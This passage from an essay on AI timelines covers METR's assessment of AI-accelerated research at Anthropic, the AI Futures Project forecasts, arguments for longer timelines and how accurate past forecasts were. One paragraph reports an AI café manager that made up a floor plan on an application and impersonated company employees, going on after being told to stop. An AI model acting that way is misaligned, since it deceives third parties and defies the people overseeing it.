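AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies and do part of the research. If they take over more of the work as they improve, progress will speed up, and forecasts that extend past trends will give dates that are too late. Outsiders knew little about how strong this effect was until METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. A group of forecasters who model the effect then moved their forecasts for AI that can replace human AI researchers to 2027.

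### The feedback loop

Better AI does more research, and that research makes the next AI better. The loop slows because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones, and because most ideas need testing, which takes computing power. Chips and data centres take years to build, however good the software is.

A simple model shows when the loop outruns the growing difficulty. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that gets twice as much out of each chip then amounts to twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before:

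| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 |

If *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without new chips, which forecasters call a software-only singularity. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. Estimates of *r* are rough, and plausible values lie on both sides of 1.

For now, people do part of the work, which also limits the speed-up. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only ten times faster.

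### AI 2027 and its critic

The best-known forecast built on this loop is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses its AI to do AI research. In early 2026 the AI speeds up the company's progress in algorithms by 50%. By March 2027 OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any human, but progress in algorithms is only about four times faster than with humans alone, because experiments still need computing power and coding is only part of the job. By September a later model makes progress about 50 times faster, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. The team considered 2027 a likely year for these developments, though their median dates were later.

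Those dates came partly from a model that extended METR's trend in task length. In many of its simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. In a June 2025 critique, the blogger titotal objected mainly that such a curve gives an early date from almost any starting point. If the first doubling takes four months, a horizon that starts at one hour reaches a work-month in 22 months, and one that starts at one second reaches it in 35. So an AI whose starting horizon is 3,600 times shorter gets there only 13 months later, rather than the almost four years later it would be with a constant doubling time. Titotal also found that the curve, when extended back in time, didn't match METR's earlier measurements.

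Eli Lifland, one of the model's main authors, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. But he and Kokotajlo defended the shape of the curve, arguing that an AI that can do whatever a person can do has no maximum task length, so its horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but it doesn't establish when, and the original dates depended heavily on an early bend. In December 2025 the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which put full automation of coding several years later, partly because it assumed less help from AI before that point.

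### Extending the uplift

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading company's research. The company's effective compute grows as it buys chips and finds better algorithms, and once effective compute reaches a certain level, the company has an Automated Coder. That level is hard to choose. The first version of the model estimated it from time horizons, which measure how long a task an AI can complete. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. They prefer uplift because it is easier to guess how much an Automated Coder would speed up coding than to guess its time horizon.

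A simple version of the uplift method extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling of uplift minus one every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

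The result changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Input changed | Doublings | Months | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | March 2030 |
| Automated Coder at 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

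All of these values have some support except the ten-month doubling, which is included to show the effect of a much slower trend. A METR experiment from early 2026 found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an April 2026 survey. The full AI Futures Model gives 32 for an Automated Coder.

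The doubling time comes mostly from the same staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthens it again in deference to colleagues who think the trend is slower.

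The full model also lets AI's help speed up later progress, and each author weights the methods differently. Their August 2026 forecasts for an Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

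The three forecasts roughly agree on how soon it could happen, but their latest dates differ by decades. All three assume that companies develop AI as fast as the technology allows.

### Can staff judge their own speed-up?

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models were much weaker then, so the slowdown can't be used to estimate AI's effect today, but the programmers were wrong even about the direction of the effect. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed.

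Lifland and colleagues reply that the bias matters less for the doubling time. If staff always report twice the true gain, the reported gain (uplift minus one) is twice as large in every survey but doubles just as often. This holds only if the exaggeration stays constant. Staff could well become more enthusiastic with each impressive new model, and the surveys would then overstate how fast uplift is growing.

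The amount of code engineers merge is an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. A model can write much more code than a careful engineer would for the same task.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

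A better measure is how fast the models themselves improve. METR tried to measure this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

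METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the growth of scores since October 2025 with the growth from March 2024 until then:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
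| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 1.4 figure is the hardest to reconcile with the headline. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would mean that some of the apparent speed-up isn't real, while the second would leave it mostly intact.

The doubling also applies only to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this restriction when it reports that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Since models still do much worse on messy work, doubling the pace on well-specified tasks may not double the pace of progress towards AGI.

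METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the speed-up. METR's reasons for the 80% figure are not public. Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information from the assessment, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

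Readers therefore have to take the 80% largely on trust. One reason to give it some weight is that METR's staff hadn't expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz also explains that outsiders could miss the acceleration because the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, while the unreleased models are not.

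Anthropic's statements were more cautious. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In a private version, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A company with safety commitments tied to such a threshold has a motive to report a number slightly below it, so Anthropic has a reason to understate the speed-up as well as a reason to exaggerate it.

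A forecast can easily count this acceleration twice. METR's latest doubling time for task length, about 3.6 months, is based on recent models, so it already reflects whatever help AI gave in building them. Dates extrapolated from it would move earlier only if progress accelerated further.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold researchers

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that, because their work is only one driver of progress. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and hasn't seen the secret evidence.

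Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so its growth rate is the sum of the two growth rates. If each used to contribute half, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute while training computation grows as before. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it, and uses a range of two to three times.

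Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine by multiplication, a standard form in economics called Cobb-Douglas:

pace of discovery = √(research labour × experiment computation)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the pace requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. So the uplift in labour must be between about fourfold and ninefold.

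The third step allows for rising difficulty. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. Human staff numbers grow at roughly their old rate, so AI has to supply the rest of the labour. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the necessary uplift after several months is around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from their internal models.

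An uplift of 10 does more than a tenfold increase in staff would, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks. To work 12 times faster overall, researchers can spend at most a twelfth of the old time, about 8%, on everything that AI doesn't speed up, including meetings and waiting for experiments. That is hard to believe of a whole company. And Cotra's own figure depends heavily on METR's estimate of the overall pace. Her first two steps, applied to the whole range of METR's estimates, give these results when algorithms used to contribute between half and two thirds of the growth:

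| Overall pace | Pace of algorithms | Uplift to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

If the figure for all developers' models is the right one, researchers are perhaps three times faster. That is still remarkable, but much closer to what Kokotajlo assumed in August for coding alone.

### The move to 2027

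METR's assessment changed the AI Futures forecasts within a week. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI contributed a factor of 1.7 to the acceleration. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. They estimate that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

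All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would choose this AI over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI, so it is much harder to build than an Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

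They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
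| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date moves later if the runs must also have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because that implies slower growth than in most runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of them use data from a single company over about a year. An error in that data could shift several dates in the same direction. The last method also treats METR's central estimate as a fact by keeping only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7, when METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3. Someone who gave a result less than a 4% chance in August, and then saw an uncertain measurement of it, should usually settle between the old forecast and the new number. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model went wrong but say they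 couldn't work out exactly where. A forecast made from its most extreme runs deserves less trust than one made from its more likely runs.

Even with that discount, 2027 is a serious possibility. The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration at all and still gives that year.

These dates also seem inconsistent with the Metaculus crowd's median for weak general AI, which was September 2027 in the latest reading. An AI that could outdo the world's best AI researchers should find SAT mathematics and an Atari game easy. Either the crowd expects far slower progress than Lifland and colleagues do, or its date mostly reflects doubts about whether anyone will run the tests.

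### Google DeepMind's contrary report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. But about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people.

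On 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (AI helping build its successors) as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He gave no figure, and his statement and the October report can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may be keeping steady a pace that would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu also had new models to promote. In Morris's *DeepMind: Our AI Models Develop Themselves* (2026), a Financial Times interview that Al Bayan ran in Arabic, he credited bets the lab had made six or seven months earlier and said that nothing had changed overnight.

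The October report is better evidence than the interview because it is a formal finding about the whole research process. But it covers only one lab, and Google may have been getting less help from its models than Anthropic was from its own. The figure of 1.4 for all developers would be consistent with AI having sped up one leading company a lot and another hardly at all.

### How much can experiments hold research back?

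Cotra's formula has a generous feature. More labour always helps, even if experiment computation never grows faster. Someone who thinks that experiments are the real bottleneck would use a formula in which the scarcer input sets a limit. The harmonic mean is a simple example. It gives a pace of 2*L*/(*L* + 1) for a labour uplift of *L* and unchanged computation:

| Uplift to researchers | Pace of discovery, Cotra's formula | Pace of discovery, harmonic mean |
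|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |

If the pace of discovery is modelled as a harmonic mean, even infinitely fast researchers could only double it, because they would spend nearly all their time waiting for results. A runaway loop would require far more data centres.

METR's central estimate is evidence against a limit as low as 2. By Cotra's first step, an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 would require algorithms to improve between 2.05 and 2.4 times as fast as before, which exceeds the limit. An overall speed-up of 1.4 would require them to improve at most 1.8 times as fast, which is within the limit. Uncertainty about the current pace therefore also makes it uncertain whether the pace can keep rising.

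Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, though, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the argument that matters most for 2027. Researchers can partly get around a shortage of computation by testing ideas on smaller models and choosing their experiments better. An AI with good research judgment would help with both, which is why Lifland and colleagues focus so much on that skill.

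Training time also limits the speedup, because many new algorithms help only once a company has trained a model with them. In August, Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their forecasting model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. If a full training run takes three months, a company can complete only about four a year one after another, however fast its AI works. Some improvements, such as more efficient ways of running a finished model, don't have to wait for the next run.

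## Why do some expect much longer timelines?

People who expect AGI in the 2040s or later mostly accept that AI is improving fast. Some think current models lack abilities that are very hard to train. Others point to how slowly organisations change, limits on chips and money, or how rarely revolutionary technologies arrive. These arguments are about AGI or AI's economic effects, and they hardly affect forecasts of weak general AI, since current models may already be close to passing its tests.

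The LEAP panel's forecasts fit this pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected an AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Yet both groups put AGI around 2050, so they must expect something other than the length of software tasks to cause the delay. METR's November results suggest that GPT-6 Astra may already be near the eight-hour mark, which would make the software forecast years too late without refuting the AGI forecast.

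### Abilities that are hard to train

Much of recent models' skill comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, which provides quick and clear feedback. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin points out that most jobs don't offer such feedback. A chief executive's decision may take years to show results, and even then nobody can be sure it was right. The case for long timelines assumes that training on checkable tasks does little to improve models' performance on other work.

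In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 did much better on well-defined tasks than on long, messy ones. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-defined professional tasks from 44 occupations, AI graders preferred the human's answer to Fable's less than 5% of the time. AA-Briefcase gives a model about a month of work and thousands of disorganised files. Fable had the best score, but it fully completed only about 3% of the tasks.

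Tests in real businesses give similar results. The company Andon Labs put an AI manager, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and usually ordered the day's food on time. But it also bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them, and made up a floor plan when applying for outdoor seating. To try to get an alcohol licence, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though Wiblin points out that most cafés opened by humans fail too.

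Newer models still have this weakness. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests*, describes SWE-CoWork, a November benchmark that places models in a simulated software company. Each of its 101 assignments comes with 26 simulated colleagues, who hold scattered and sometimes conflicting pieces of the requirements. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the functional tests of their code but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

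The 8% completion rate makes models look less capable than they are, because the scoring is all or nothing. Suppose an assignment has five or six requirements, and a model has a 63% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all of them only 6% to 10% of the time. If its chance of meeting each requirement rose to 90%, it would complete more than half of the assignments. Real assignments are less simple than this, but a low completion rate can rise quickly as individual errors become rarer.

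Something like that happened with coding agents. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, he described them as powerful alien tools. Sceptics had said that agents would first need continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved that problem. Instead, the models had become less likely to fail at each step, which made it worthwhile to delegate well-specified jobs to them.

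This is a reason not to assume that a missing ability blocks every milestone. It is harder to see how AGI could do without learning on the job, though, because much of a person's skill comes from months in the same role. The models in Epoch AI's card-game experiment hardly improved over 30 attempts, and that result hasn't been overturned.

Doubts about AI's originality have held up much less well. When OpenAI's model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May, Wiblin was unsure what to make of it, and said he was a little surprised that AI hadn't done more in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that a year later, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the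 Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems, which he had found with Claude. The claim that AI only remixes what people have written can no longer support a long timeline. But few subjects are as easy to check as mathematics, so the proof is weak evidence about whether AI can run a café.

Developers can pay people to record themselves doing a job, then train the next model on the recordings. This should be effective for common office tasks, but much less effective for founding a company or leading a five-year research programme, where each example takes years and there are few good ones to copy. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* likewise argues that a shortage of data could hold back AI that is otherwise able to improve itself. In *AI is not a normal technology*, however, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that nobody has given a reason why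 AI can't learn a given human skill.

How much this delays AGI depends on how well skills learned on checkable work carry over to messy work. Wiblin says that outsiders don't know, and that the companies haven't published what they know. If the skills carry over well, the delay could be a few years. It would last decades only if they carry over poorly and developers also go a long time without finding another way to train the skills needed for messy work. Weak general AI doesn't require those skills, since its four tests are short and have clear results.

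### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will change society slowly even if the models keep improving. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they aren't predicting a small effect. They forecast that the economic and social effects will come "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

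Electricity is their main precedent. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took about 40 years. A hospital or a bank that adopts AI would similarly have to change its procedures, training and rules on who is responsible for mistakes.

Software companies are a hard test for this view, because they adopted AI early and the models are especially good at their work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 700 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared early adopters with companies that adopted later or not at all, assuming that all would otherwise have followed similar paths. The August version used data up to March 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck.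 That's the Good News*, reports results from a November update with data up to August.

| Change after adopting coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Code submissions for review | +23% | +36% |
| Finished tasks | no significant change; more than +12% ruled out | +14%, borderline significance |

Much of the extra code waits in a queue for review. In the November version, submissions took 56% longer to approve, and reviewers left 39% more comments on each change. In 83% of cases the reviewer already knew the relevant part of the code, so a company can't clear the queue just by hiring more people.

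The update weakens the August result, which people often cite as proof that coding agents produce more code but no more software. The new estimate for finished tasks is above the earlier version's plausible range. Better models may explain the change, though the sample of companies also changed. In both versions, finished work rises much less than code does. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* finds the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Three successive kinds of AI tool together raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but releases by only 30%.

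Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If code review continues at its current pace, software output rises 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341%. AI companies are already trying to remove this bottleneck. In November Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which lets AI agents review, fix and approve code changes. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to take years to settle questions like whether customers can trust such a tool with important software.

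AI companies' sales are evidence against slow adoption. Wiblin calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at an annualised 700% in the first half of 2026, and doubts that any industry of that size has grown faster. This shows that organisations can start paying for AI very quickly, although the coding studies show that spending isn't the same as benefit. In How to Think About Technology (2026), *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian describes the way people fit AI into their lives as so ordinary that it is boring. That is compatible with fast sales, since a tool can spread quickly while people use it for much the same work as before.

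As of November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor still held their main claim. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but still expect the pace of transformation to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is right unless a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He wants people to take that possibility seriously, but doesn't think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

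The argument is therefore mainly about economic effects. An AI company could build AGI and use it internally long before hospitals had adopted it. If the danger is that a very capable system deceives its own developers, slow adoption by hospitals offers no protection. Slow diffusion would delay AGI itself only if AI had to learn the missing skills from experience in real workplaces, as Second Thoughts suggests when it asks whether AGI can be developed in an ivory tower. In that case, a law firm that spent years deciding whether to let AI handle its cases would also delay the experience that the AI needs.

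Narayanan and Kapoor once disagreed less with the AI 2027 team than it seemed. In the joint statement *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), Kapoor and that team expected AI to saturate existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. The AI 2027 team now thinks AI will probably outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with that statement.

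### Chips, electricity and money

AI companies have been adding computing power faster than the world can expand chip production. Wiblin estimates that available AI computing power grows about threefold a year, while the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows only about 20%. Better chips make up part of the difference. The rest comes from diverting production from phones, games consoles and ordinary computers, which can't continue once AI takes most of the supply. Wiblin expects the industry to be close to that point by 2030.

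The effect on a forecast could be large. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times as much computing power as developers have now. This number is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true one:

| Yearly growth in computing power | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 |
| 1.5 times | 17 |
| 1.2 times | 38 |

Better algorithms, particularly if AI helps find them, would shorten all of these waits. Still, with a slowdown around 2030, the chance of AGI is high in the next few years and lower in each later year. This is why Wiblin can think full automation of AI research is plausible in 2028 and also see a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s.

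Electricity is another constraint. In 2025, the median LEAP expert expected AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030, about seven times its share at the time. Growth on that scale requires new power stations and grid connections, which take much longer to build than a model takes to train.

Money could run out before either. Wiblin estimates that technology companies are spending about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Because chips wear out or become obsolete, he thinks the data centres must bring in roughly that much each year to give investors a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic were together on course to be taking in just over $200 billion a year by the end of the year. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *Today’s AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow* (2026) argues that the gap may never close, because customers will stop renting AI once it is cheap enough to own and run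 themselves. Some investors seem nervous too. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price within days of going on sale in November.

So far, AI companies have been short of chips rather than customers. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, although much better chips were available. If the investors did lose confidence, the largest training runs would shrink and AGI would probably come later. But cheap AI that anyone can own would also spread faster, so the financial argument for a delay partly weakens the argument from slow adoption.

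In January Wiblin made a related argument that models were improving largely by thinking for longer, which would eventually make them cost more than people. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then analyzed METR's data and found that the cost of a successful task had stayed at around 3% of the human cost even as tasks got longer. Wiblin withdrew most of his argument.

None of these limits would delay weak general AI by much. Reaching it requires someone to run four tests on a model of about the current size, and a financial crash wouldn't remove existing models.

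### How rarely such technologies arrive

The remaining argument does not depend on how AI works. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, asked what probability a person should give AGI if they knew only how long researchers had been trying to build it and how much effort they had put in. He called the answer a semi-informative prior. By AGI he meant AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

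The simplest version treats each year of research as an attempt that might succeed. Let *p* be the chance of success in the first year and *n* the number of years that have passed without success. The chance of success in the next year is then:

1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

The chance falls as failures accumulate, because each failure is a sign that the problem is hard. To choose *p*, Davidson looked at how often other ambitious projects had succeeded, including famous mathematical conjectures and technologies that transformed work. He settled on about 1 in 300, and considered values from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable.

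AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2026 there have been 70 years without AGI. With *p* at 1 in 300, the chance for 2027 is 1 in 370, or about 0.3%. Repeating the calculation for each later year gives these totals:

| First-year chance | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 6% |

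Counting each year as one attempt to build AGI understates recent progress, because AI research now has far more people and computing power than it did in 1956. Davidson therefore also measured attempts by growth in research effort and in computing power. In 2021, his central estimates of the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

These figures are a useful check on excitement, but they are only a starting point, as Davidson intended. They leave out the evidence about how close AGI is, and there is now a lot of it. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 6% chance of AGI by 2050, and thinks the AI systems of 2026 are 20 times as likely to exist if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 6:94 to 120:94, which is a probability of 56%. To stay at 6%, the forecaster would have to argue that the systems of 2026 are no evidence that AGI is near, which is very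 hard to believe.

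## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Over the past few years, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and how much money it would earn. But predictions that AI would soon match people at everything have usually been too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They also found that experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and that then-current predictions closely resembled the ones that had already failed.

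Researchers have done better with narrower questions. AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked about 32 specific milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that the 352 respondents had judged the overall pace of progress about right.

### Recent forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

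| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
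| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd made his two benchmark forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel, and most other panelists expected even less progress. Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, even in a tournament with cash prizes.

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. The researchers' median was 28 years too late, and Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters still gave a 5% chance of a solution that year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that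 Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest that some of the error came from underestimating the pace of progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

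The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December, up from 1.5, implies that the horizon would double every seven months, its average pace since 2019. If it doubled every four months, which is closer to the recent pace, it would reach about 6.4 hours, near Todd's forecast of six. Whatever their reasoning, the experts gave a forecast that matched the old trend more than two years after progress had sped up.

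Todd made a milder version of this mistake in early 2025, when he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one. Such forecasts underestimate progress if the faster trend continues and overestimate it otherwise. Giving the two trends equal weight was reasonable at the time, but the same error is harder to excuse in 2026.

Forecasters didn't underestimate everything. Most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

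### The 2022 tournament

Of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 38 have now resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to four AI outcomes that happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
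| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
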